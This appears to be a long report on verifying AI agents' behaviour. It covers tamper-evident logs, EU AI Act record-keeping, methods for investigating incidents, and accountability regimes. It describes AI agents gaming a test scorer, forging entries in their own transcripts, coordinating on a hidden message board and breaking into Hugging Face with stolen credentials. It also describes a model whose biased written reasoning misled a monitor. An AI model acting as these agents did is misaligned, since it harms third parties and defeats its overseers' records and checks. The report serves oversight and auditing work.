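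The customer should also note how many entries there were, because a developer could cut entries 3 and 4 off the end and the remaining log, ending in 90fe, would still be a valid chain. The verification steps in Sharif's draft check the hashes, the order of the times and any signatures, but do not compare the log with a copy held elsewhere. A keeper with the signing key could therefore rewrite the whole log and still pass these checks.

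An assessor also has to check what the hash covers. In Stone's format, it covers the row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, time and previous hash, but not the inputs or outputs. The inputs matter most for the coding-agent claim, and the keeper could replace "build-7" with "repo-1" there without causing the check to fail, although Stone claims that a change to any field is detectable.

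### From a chain to a tree

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that a single entry belongs to a log. If the assessor holds the log's final hash, the keeper has to supply a hash for every entry after the one in question. In a chain with a million entries, that averages half a million hashes, or 16 megabytes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proposed a log in the shape of a tree. It builds on the Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one is left. With four entries:

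> A = H(entry 1), B = H(entry 2), C = H(entry 3), D = H(entry 4)
>
> AB = H(A ‖ B), CD = H(C ‖ D)
>
> root = H(AB ‖ CD)

```
            root
           /    \
         AB      CD
        /  \    /  \
       A    B  C    D
       |    |  |    |
       1    2  3    4
```

The root plays the same part as the last hash in a chain, because a change to any entry changes it.

Certificate Transparency uses trees of this kind on the public internet. A browser recognises a bank's website by its certificate, a signed document from a certification authority. If an authority issues the certificate to the wrong person, that person can pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, so the bank can look for any it didn't request. The IETF document RFC 6962 set out the first version, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162) replaces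 it with an experimental second one. Before hashing, the second version adds one marker byte to the front of an entry and a different one to the front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the assessor holds the root and wants to check entry 3:

1. The keeper supplies entry 3 and the hashes D and AB.
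2. The assessor hashes entry 3 to get C.
3. The assessor hashes C with D to get CD.
4. The assessor hashes AB with CD and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log when the keeper computed that root. The proof needed two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a proof for a log of about a million (2^20) entries needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes.

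Crosby and Wallach built a prototype and tested it on a log of 80 million events. A complete proof for one event took about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a chain. Their proofs are longer than the minimum partly because they also include the path to the newest event. The prototype could add 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. If the coding agent carried out two million tasks a month and each task produced 50 entries, the log would grow by about 39 entries a second, so the computing power required would not justify leaving this out.

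A consistency proof shows that an old log is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose the assessor visited when the log had only three entries and kept its root, H(AB ‖ C). After the fourth entry arrives, the keeper supplies AB, C and D. The assessor rebuilds the old root from AB and C, and the new one from all three. If both match, the first three entries have not changed. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit for the length of such a proof, which works out at 21 hashes for a million entries. An assessor who comes in March and again in September has to keep only the old root and the number of entries between visits.

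Trees also work when only some customers have agreed to take part in an assessment. The developer can prove that 50 customers' entries are in the log while revealing only hashes from the rest.

An inclusion proof covers only the entries that the keeper hands over. If the assessor asks for every entry in which the agent contacted an unlisted address, the developer might return three out of five, each with a valid proof. Crosby and Wallach solve this by having the recorder flag each entry of the relevant kind when it writes it. Every pair above a flagged entry carries the flag too. Because the hashes cover the flags, the keeper can return the flagged entries with proof that the branches it skipped contain no flag. The same method can show that a keeper deleted only entries that it had agreed to delete. The method depends on the recorder setting the flags correctly.

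### Signatures, witnesses and two versions of the log

A keeper normally signs each root, together with the number of entries and the time. The signature prevents the keeper from later denying what it published, but it does not make the log accurate. If the assessor finds two different signed roots for the same number of entries, the pair is proof of misconduct.

The public key for checking these signatures has to come from a reliable source. A file in Stone's format contains the log, the public key and the program that checks them both. This is convenient, but a forger could supply a false log with a new key and a program that always reports success. Stone acknowledges that nothing in the file establishes whose key it is. The assessor should get the key through another channel and use its own checking program.

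Even with good signatures, the developer could keep two logs. It could show a customer a log in which the agent logged in to build-7, and show the assessor one in which the agent read repo-1 again. Each log would have its own signed root, and every proof within it would be valid. Nobody would notice unless the customer and the assessor compared roots. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log that shows different views to different people can get around their checks, so users still have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They call the exchange of roots among users gossip and leave it to later research. Crosby and Wallach suggest either such an exchange or a public announcement, for instance in a newspaper.

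A witness, an independent party that keeps or countersigns a log's published root, makes this comparison routine, so the developer cannot change past entries unnoticed. Each time the developer sends a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof between it and the last root it signed, and refuses to sign if the proof fails. The witness handles only hashes and never sees customer data, so the work takes few resources and could be done by a university, a customer or even a competitor.

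Several witnesses are harder to corrupt than one. Suppose the developer uses five, and customers accept a root only if four have countersigned it. Any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, so to get two conflicting roots accepted, the developer would need three witnesses willing to sign both. The log would still work with one witness offline.

Witnesses protect only the entries covered by roots they have already received. If the developer sends a root every hour, it can still rewrite the last hour of entries, which may be enough time to notice an embarrassing login and remove it. Certificate Transparency has a similar gap, because a log may wait for a fixed period before adding a new certificate. In the meantime, the log gives the submitter a signed receipt, which is evidence against the log if it later fails to produce the entry. The coding agent's developer could also send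 each customer a receipt, with the latest root, at the end of every task.

Crosby and Wallach insist that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody examines it, since a keeper who knows that nobody will audit a root can change the entries behind it. The checks can be random. If the assessor demands proofs for one root in ten and the developer tampers on 20 occasions, the chance that all of it goes undetected is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A single act of tampering would go undetected nine times out of ten, so the witnesses should check every root when a claim contains the word "never".

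### False entries and missing ones

Hashes, signatures and witnesses protect an entry only after somebody has written it. If the recorder writes "Agent reads repo-1" when the agent logged in to build-7, the tree will preserve the false entry. If the recorder writes nothing, every proof will still succeed. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious participant could enter garbage, and promise only that nobody can secretly hide or change an event after it has been correctly inserted. Stone's draft says it cannot prove that the recorded inputs and outputs occurred, or that the times are right. It lists completeness among the things it proves, but this means only that nobody has removed entries from the chain.

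Sequence numbers help reveal missing entries. The gateway that passes the agent's commands to its tools can number each command in order before the recorder sees it, so a log that jumps from 1,041 to 1,043 is missing an entry. The gateway and the recorder should be separate programs, ideally with different people in charge, because anyone who controls both can delete an entry and renumber the rest. The recorder can also write a short entry every minute when no commands arrive, so that it leaves a visible gap if it stops. Neither measure detects a command that bypasses the gateway.

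An independent recording point may reveal gaps in the agent's log. The agent's software records the instructions and commands, while the firewall at the edge of the customer's network records where the traffic goes. If the firewall shows a connection to build-7 at 14:05 and the agent's log has nothing for that minute, one of the two records is wrong. The comparison requires clocks that agree and a way to tell the agent's traffic from that of the customer's staff, such as a network address that only the agent uses. Traffic between two machines inside the network may never reach the firewall, so the customer might need a second recording point inside the network.

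The assessor can also compare the log with records kept by whoever the agent interacted with. For instance, a code repository keeps its own list of visits. The assessor could draw 200 of the agent's visits at random from that list and look for each one in the developer's log. If all 200 are there, the assessor can use the formula for clean test runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the log omits less than about 1.5% of such visits.

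But those 200 visits were all to a system the customer had authorised. A developer that wanted to hide violations would omit only the visits to unlisted systems, and the log would still pass this check. The unlisted systems' own records would show whether any visits were omitted, but their owners have no agreement with the assessor and may not know about the visits. Firewall records are more useful here because they cover both listed and unlisted addresses.

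The assessor could also create test events. It could open an ordinary customer account under another name, set up a small network that it owns, and send ten requests from the agent's workspace to a server that is not on the list. It would then ask for that account's log along with the 50 others. If any of the ten requests is missing, the log leaves out events that the assessor needs to see. If all ten are there, the log records this kind of event at least when nobody has a special reason to hide it.

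An enclave's attestation can confirm which logging software was running, but it cannot rule out a way to bypass that software. These methods work best together, because a developer that wanted to hide one login would then have to falsify the agent's log, the gateway's numbers and the records of a firewall someone else owns.

### What the EU AI Act requires

According to a common claim, the European Union's AI Act demands tamper-evident logs. The articles on logging contain no such demand.

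The European Commission's *Article 12* page says that the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes: recognising risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or protection against later changes.

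Article 19, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to keep the logs under their control. Stone, who presents AIVS as a way to satisfy the article, concedes that it specifies no format. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Both articles concern having and keeping logs, so a company could comply with their wording by storing an ordinary text file that any administrator can edit.

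A regulator might well decide that such a file fails to provide the "traceability" that Article 12 also mentions. That would be an interpretation of a general word, and the Act requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Sharif's draft goes further and attributes to Article 12(2) a duty to follow recognised standards or common specifications, but the article contains no such duty.

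Sharif's draft, from March 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the logging rules, but that date has changed. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under the product laws in Annex I, such as machinery. An ordinary coding agent probably belongs to neither group, so its assessor cannot rely on the Act for a log and should require one in the contract.

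### Standards still in draft

Two formal standards would fill in some of the detail, but neither was final in mid-2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had just become a final draft in June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September.

The European standard is *prEN 18229-1*, from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It entered its public enquiry on 28 May 2026 and was listed for publication on 30 May 2027. The European Commission had not yet harmonised it, which would allow a company that follows the standard to presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. Publication could come sooner than listed. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the two bodies agreed in October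 2025 to skip the final vote on some AI standards if the enquiry vote is positive.

Judging by VDE's description, the international draft is mainly about how to run a logging system. It covers when to write an entry, what to record about errors, who may read or delete entries, and how to make secure backups. A third party may have access only if it can keep the logs confidential and intact and delete them when it no longer needs them. That is a reasonable condition for an outside assessor. The draft prescribes no fixed format, and VDE's description mentions no hash chain and no outside witness. A company might therefore follow the finished standard and still be able to rewrite its log without anyone noticing.

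Sharif and Stone propose hash chains, but their documents are individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed. Such drafts lapse after six months unless the author renews them, and both were due to expire in September 2026. An assessor could still borrow from them, such as Sharif's list of outcomes or Stone's account of what a log cannot prove. If the coding agent's developer advertises a log that conforms to either draft, the assessor still has to find out which fields the hash covers and who outside the company holds a copy of the latest hash.

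## Investigating an incident from the logs

Suppose a software company complains that somebody logged in to its server, build-7, on 12 May from a network address that belongs to the coding agent. At the time, the agent was working for one of the company's clients. The assessor has to find out from the logs what the agent did, why, and whether it has done the same elsewhere.

### The order of work

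The order matters because some evidence disappears within hours, and a question asked too early can spoil a later answer.

1. **Preserve the records.** The developer stops all deletion and copies the agent's log, the firewall records and the filter's settings to storage that neither the agent nor the staff involved can change. It also keeps the same release in working order, so that the assessor can rerun it.
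2. **Establish what is missing.** The assessor compares the log with the firewall records and lists the gaps.
3. **Build a timeline.** Clocks differ, so the assessor finds an event that appears in two records, such as the login itself, and uses it to line them up.
4. **Look for other cases.** The assessor searches for sessions that resemble this one and reads a random sample of the rest.
5. **Interview staff.** The assessor asks the engineers what they remember before showing them the timeline, because people tend to fit their memories to a document.
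6. **Test rival explanations.** Each explanation should predict something in the records that the others do not.
7. **Report the limits.** The report lists what the assessor asked for and did not get, and the questions that remain open.

For the login to build-7, the sixth step might start from this table:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The agent wanted a faster way to finish | A slow or failing task just before the login |
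| Somebody tricked the agent | A file or web page naming build-7, which the agent read first |
| The customer had authorised the server | Another name on the task's list that leads to the same address |
| An employee logged in | A firewall entry with no matching command from the agent |

If the agent read a suspicious file, the assessor can rerun the task from the step before the login, fifty times with the file and fifty times without it. A large difference in how often the agent logs in would be better evidence that the file caused the login than anything in the log.

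METR published its approach to such investigations on 28 July 2026. As The Decoder describes it, investigators first establish the facts, including which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which takes experiments as well as logs. In the second part, they look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner. A day later, it agreed to carry out such an investigation at OpenAI.

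### Who could see what in the Hugging Face case

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its logs showed what the intruder had done but not whose agent it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, linked it to the break-in on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July.

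The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were supposed to work alone, but some had begun leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. Three parties investigated from different positions:

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
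| Records | Its own breach logs | Its own systems, transcripts and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board, interviews with nine researchers |
| Time | First account on 16 July | From 19 July; report on 26 August | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August; report on 26 August |
| Terms | Published its own findings | Published its own findings, after outside advisers such as CrowdStrike had checked the main ones | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models; OpenAI could redact non-public information |

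METR and Redwood worked as one team and wrote one report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), so neither checked the other's work. It answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI. Six resemble questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had handled the incident.

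OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. That is a reason to read the report's milder phrases with some care.

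Because of the exclusions, the public has only OpenAI's word on the warnings it missed. OpenAI reports that agents were already exchanging notes on the server in May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Even after a second investigation in early July, the managers responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the dates, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that the list is complete.

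### How the investigators reached their figures

The report's three best-known figures are about 1,200 agents on the message board, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. The evidence for them differs considerably in quality.

The first matches the result of a simple text search. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. It searched their transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the message board's location. A transcript is the full record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, of which 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

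Counting the messages took more work. The copy of the board held about 20 million entries, and 1.2 million of them began with the two letters that agents used to mark a message. Most of these entries were fragments of files, because an entry could hold only a short text. The investigators used software to reassemble the fragments and found about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They estimate that the entries they could not classify contain a few thousand more.

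The figure of 700 depends most on judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and marked each agent that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for instance by looking online for leaked passwords. An agent that joined in briefly counted the same as one that directed the others, so a stricter definition would give a smaller number.

None of these figures shows how often an agent would behave this way. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board when the attack began and that over 90% of them soon joined in, but these agents were already breaking the rules by using the board. The study left out the many agents that never found the board.

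### Missing and falsified records

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion's known steps. To test whether this set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of these to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six.

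Fifteen messages are too few to give a reliable percentage, so OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000. About 300 of these clearly concerned the attack. OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so a report based on those transcripts would have left out most of it. OpenAI then invited the team back and gave it the 1,196 transcripts from the simpler search.

In the enlarged set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and a likely author for six more. They conclude that the agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the messages. But a single miss in 100 might also occur by chance if the true share were as low as about 95%, so "well over" slightly overstates what can be concluded from this sample. The transcripts also have gaps, partly because the agents' containers sometimes reset and erased recent activity. The investigators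 estimate that they saw a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contain false entries, in which an agent made the record show one command or result in place of another. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Every case the team found was a small, obvious test, but a skilful forgery might leave no trace. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record and observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

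OpenAI also preserved some records better than others. When it replaced the first compromised package server in early July, it kept a copy of the old server's storage. The new server started empty, and the outside team saw earlier messages only in one agent's transcript. OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July. By then agents had held administrator rights over the machines behind it for at least a day, so they could have deleted messages, though the investigators think this unlikely. OpenAI had also shut down and encrypted the main model, a sensible precaution that prevented the outside team from rerunning it to test an explanation.

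The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the team reconstructed it. Agents sometimes learned the time from a command or a website. The team used these moments as fixed points and spread the other actions evenly between them. To check the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few fixed points. Readers can therefore trust the general order of events, but not an argument that depends on which of two agents acted a few seconds earlier.

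### Random samples and targeted searches

OpenAI's first selection was a targeted search and, like most such searches, it mainly found what the searchers already knew about. Investigators still use targeted searches because a random sample can easily miss rare events. Suppose the coding agent's customers run two million sessions in May, and 1 in 1,000 contains a violation. By the formula for clean test runs, an assessor who reads 3,000 random sessions would miss all 2,000 violations with probability (1 − 0.001)^3,000, or about 5%. Cutting that risk to 1% would require reading about 4,600 sessions. If only 1 session in 10,000 contained a violation, a sample of 3,000 would miss all of them about 74% of the time.

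Now suppose the assessor searches for sessions in which the agent connected to an address not on the task's list. The search returns 5,000 sessions, including 1,800 of the 2,000 violations. Reading 100 of those sessions would turn up about 36 violations, enough to study how they happen.

But the remaining 200 may differ from the ones the search found. In those, the agent may have gone through an approved website that forwarded its requests, so the address looked harmless. The assessor would then wrongly conclude that the agent always connects directly, and the developer would fix only that route. The 36% is also not the rate for ordinary sessions, because the search selected suspicious ones.

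A reviewer who read a random 3,000 of the sessions that the search left out would have only about a one in four chance of finding even one of the 200 violations. A better check is to take violations discovered in other ways, such as through complaints from server owners, and count how many the search would have caught. Wijk and colleagues' test with random messages worked on the same principle.

Anthropic's first search missed the January incident at an earlier stage. The AI agents helping to pick out transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet overlooked a set of them. In the much larger second scan, software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review.

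This scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it catches most incidents. Even if the four were a random sample, a scan that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. They were also all breaches in misconfigured tests from the same supplier, so we can infer little about how well the scan would detect other kinds of incident.

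### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked. Early accounts had said they were looking for answers. A month earlier, on 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass ExploitGym.

The distinction makes sense only given what the agents believed. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the hidden text without using the flaw, but they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have submitted the text at once and passed.

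To study motive, an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Asked to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and an agent might want another's transcript either for the answer or for clues about scoring. Their conclusion is plausible, but the earlier account looks incomplete rather than wrong.

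There is stronger evidence that the agents knew they were out of bounds. Many carried on after writing that Hugging Face's systems were outside their task. The team found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so.

One OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some situations. This could also explain why so many joined when asked, but the agreement did not allow the team to test it. The team also could not find out why a large share of the agents, including every major coordinator it had identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

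### Letting AI models read the records

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading because nobody could have read these 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, and a person needs about 50 hours to read one million. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face could not use commercial AI services to analyse its breach logs, because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers and rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 events. This kept the stolen passwords in the logs on its own systems. The team at OpenAI also ran into filters against cyber misuse, until OpenAI gave it a version of Sol without them.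 Before an incident, an assessor should arrange access to a model that can be used for this work, because a victim has little time to apply for an exemption during a break-in.

AI readers make several kinds of mistake. One of the team's readers left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A scan for tampering missed the falsified entries of the agent that had founded the message board.

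The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change as routine testing. The first reader failed to make clear that this description was deceptive. A second reader thought the first might even have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

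Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they admit they might have missed some. A second reader from another developer would have been a useful check, particularly on the 122 transcripts that Sol produced.

When violations are rare, even a good AI reader can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 2,000 of the coding agent's two million sessions contain violations, and the reader catches 95% of them while flagging 1% of the clean sessions. It would flag 1,900 real violations and nearly 20,000 harmless sessions, so more than nine flags in ten would be false. The assessor therefore needs people to confirm the flagged cases before reporting a number. The assessor can also add fifty invented sessions with known violations to the set being read and count how many the reader finds.

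An enclave could allow this kind of reading when the developer will not show its customers' records to anyone. The developer and the assessor would approve a model and load it into the enclave with the logs and the assessor's questions. Only agreed outputs would leave the enclave, such as the number of sessions with an unauthorised login and the numbers of the relevant log entries. An open-weight model would suit this best because both sides could test it beforehand.

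In an enclave, however, nobody could compare the model's answers with the original text, which is how the investigators at OpenAI caught many of their readers' errors. To estimate the model's accuracy, the two sides could agree to open a small random selection, say 20 flagged sessions and 20 unflagged ones, with the customers' consent. They would also have to check that the developer had loaded all the logs, and the fingerprints held by a witness would help with this.

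### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Most of what investigators have inferred about motive comes from the models' chains of thought. An agent that copies a dataset leaves the same network record whether it wants answers or information about the scorer, so investigators may need its reasoning to tell which. The agents at OpenAI wrote openly about cheating, and a search of the transcripts found no agent trying to disguise its reasoning from the scorer, although many wanted to falsify the record of their actions.

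In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The written assumption therefore seems to have influenced the model's decision.

Claude Mythos 5 is the strongest recent case against relying heavily on a model's own writing to explain its actions. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted this as the explanation for the model's attack. Anthropic has since withdrawn that claim and says it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote. In reruns, making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, though the model acknowledged possible harm more often. Other copies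 of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning: the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. That is different from a deliberate lie. There is little evidence that the model hid a different belief, and measurements of its internals only weakly suggest a mismatch with its words. The model also stopped when Anthropic gave it unmistakable proof that it was on the real internet, so its belief about the simulation had at least some effect on its behavior.

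Such reasoning also misled a monitor. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the monitor flagged 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. An assessor should therefore have one reader examine only the actions and another examine both the actions and the reasoning, and look closely wherever the two readers disagree.

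For the login to build-7, if the agent wrote that the server is not on its list, that would be good evidence that it understood the limit. A line saying that the customer surely would not mind deserves less weight, because a model biased towards finishing its task would produce that sort of excuse. The assessor can test the excuse by rerunning the task with an explicit objection from the customer.

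METR may soon provide an outside check on Anthropic's account. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. METR therefore has more time than the team at OpenAI had, and a better chance of finding out whether the behaviour occurred elsewhere. As of 23 November 2026, METR had not listed a report on the inquiry among its publications.

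## Turning findings into consequences

Suppose the red team in the coding-agent case succeeds. A hidden instruction in a code library makes the 1 March release log in to an unlisted server on seven of ten tries, with every safeguard on. The network records confirm each login, so the developer's claim is false. The consequences depend on who receives this finding and what power they have over the developer.

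Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

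By this definition, an assessment may be accurate without anyone being held to account. The assessor can question the developer and judge its answers, but usually cannot stop a release or impose a fine. A regulator may have both powers but never learn about the seven logins. Bovens also counts informal consequences, such as public embarrassment, so an assessor who is free to publish has some power over the developer.

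### Where the finding can stop

| Who has the finding | What should follow | How it can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Tells the developer within a day and publishes after the repair | The contract lets the developer block publication |
| Developer's engineers | Repair the agent and submit it for a retest | They block that one code library and close the case |
| Board | Decides whether to pause sales or withdraw the claim | A manager grades the finding as minor, so the directors never see it |
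| Regulator | Demands an explanation and orders a remedy | Nobody has a duty to send the finding, or it falls outside the regulator's powers |
| Customers and the public | Stop buying, sue or demand better terms | Redactions hide what went wrong |

A finding is more likely to reach the board if somebody other than the product's managers can take it there. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. The scores cover only written commitments, so practice may be better. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full, unredacted report to the board and executives, and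 in some cases to regulators. The coding agent's assessor could write into the contract that the board receives the report on the same day as the engineers.

Getting a regulator to act is harder, because American laws on advanced AI mostly concern catastrophes. The June 2026 draft of a federal bill, for example, covered foreseeable risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A login to one company's server falls far below those thresholds. Ordinary consumer law may be more useful. Once the developer knows about the seven logins, it risks a charge of deceptive advertising if it keeps telling customers that the agent "never" does this. Regulators can therefore enforce a precise public claim, but not a promise to "take safety seriously".

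Customers and insurers can also write consequences into their contracts. The bank that buys the coding agent could reserve the right to cancel if an assessor refutes the claim, and an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that has not fixed the fault. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, which would make a bad result costly without the need for a new regulator.

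### Who can demand access and who can punish

The main public arrangements differ most in whether anyone can insist on an assessment that the developer does not want:

| Arrangement | Access for outsiders | Who receives the results | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model, and can appoint independent experts | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
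| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign agree to admit qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | The developer describes how it uses outside assessors | The public, through the developer's own documents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No compulsory outside audit | A state office and the public | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
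| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies agree to have an external auditor | No legal duty to report | None |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model to investigate Europe-wide risks, or when the developer's documents leave compliance unclear. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. An outside assessor cannot start this process, but could send its evidence to the EU's scientific panel, which can issue a formal alert. The Commission has no general duty to publish the evaluation, so the public may see only the penalty, if there is one.

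Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the Code appeared in July 2025. A company that signs can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while assessors are scarce, but it means that the shortage reduces the scrutiny a company faces. Regulators should therefore treat the shortage as their own problem.

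SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on developers' published safety policies and incident reports. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. They also found that many policies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". It is hard to show that a developer has broken a policy that commits it to little, so such a law works best alongside minimum standards for what the policy must contain.

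In the White House accord, President Trump and six technology companies agreed that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord could bring more assessors into these companies. But nobody could enforce it if a company dismissed its auditor after a bad report, so the auditor would have little protection.

### The federal bill

The proposed FRONTIER Act would require outside assessment of the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess whether these developers' policies adequately reduce catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a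 model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill grew out of a longer draft from June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft required audits every six months, gave auditors full access to records, staff and systems, and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In Bovens's terms, this would give an assessor's questions legal force and tie the assessor's judgement to a penalty. But the auditors would check whether each developer followed its own safety plan, and a weak plan would still be easier to follow.

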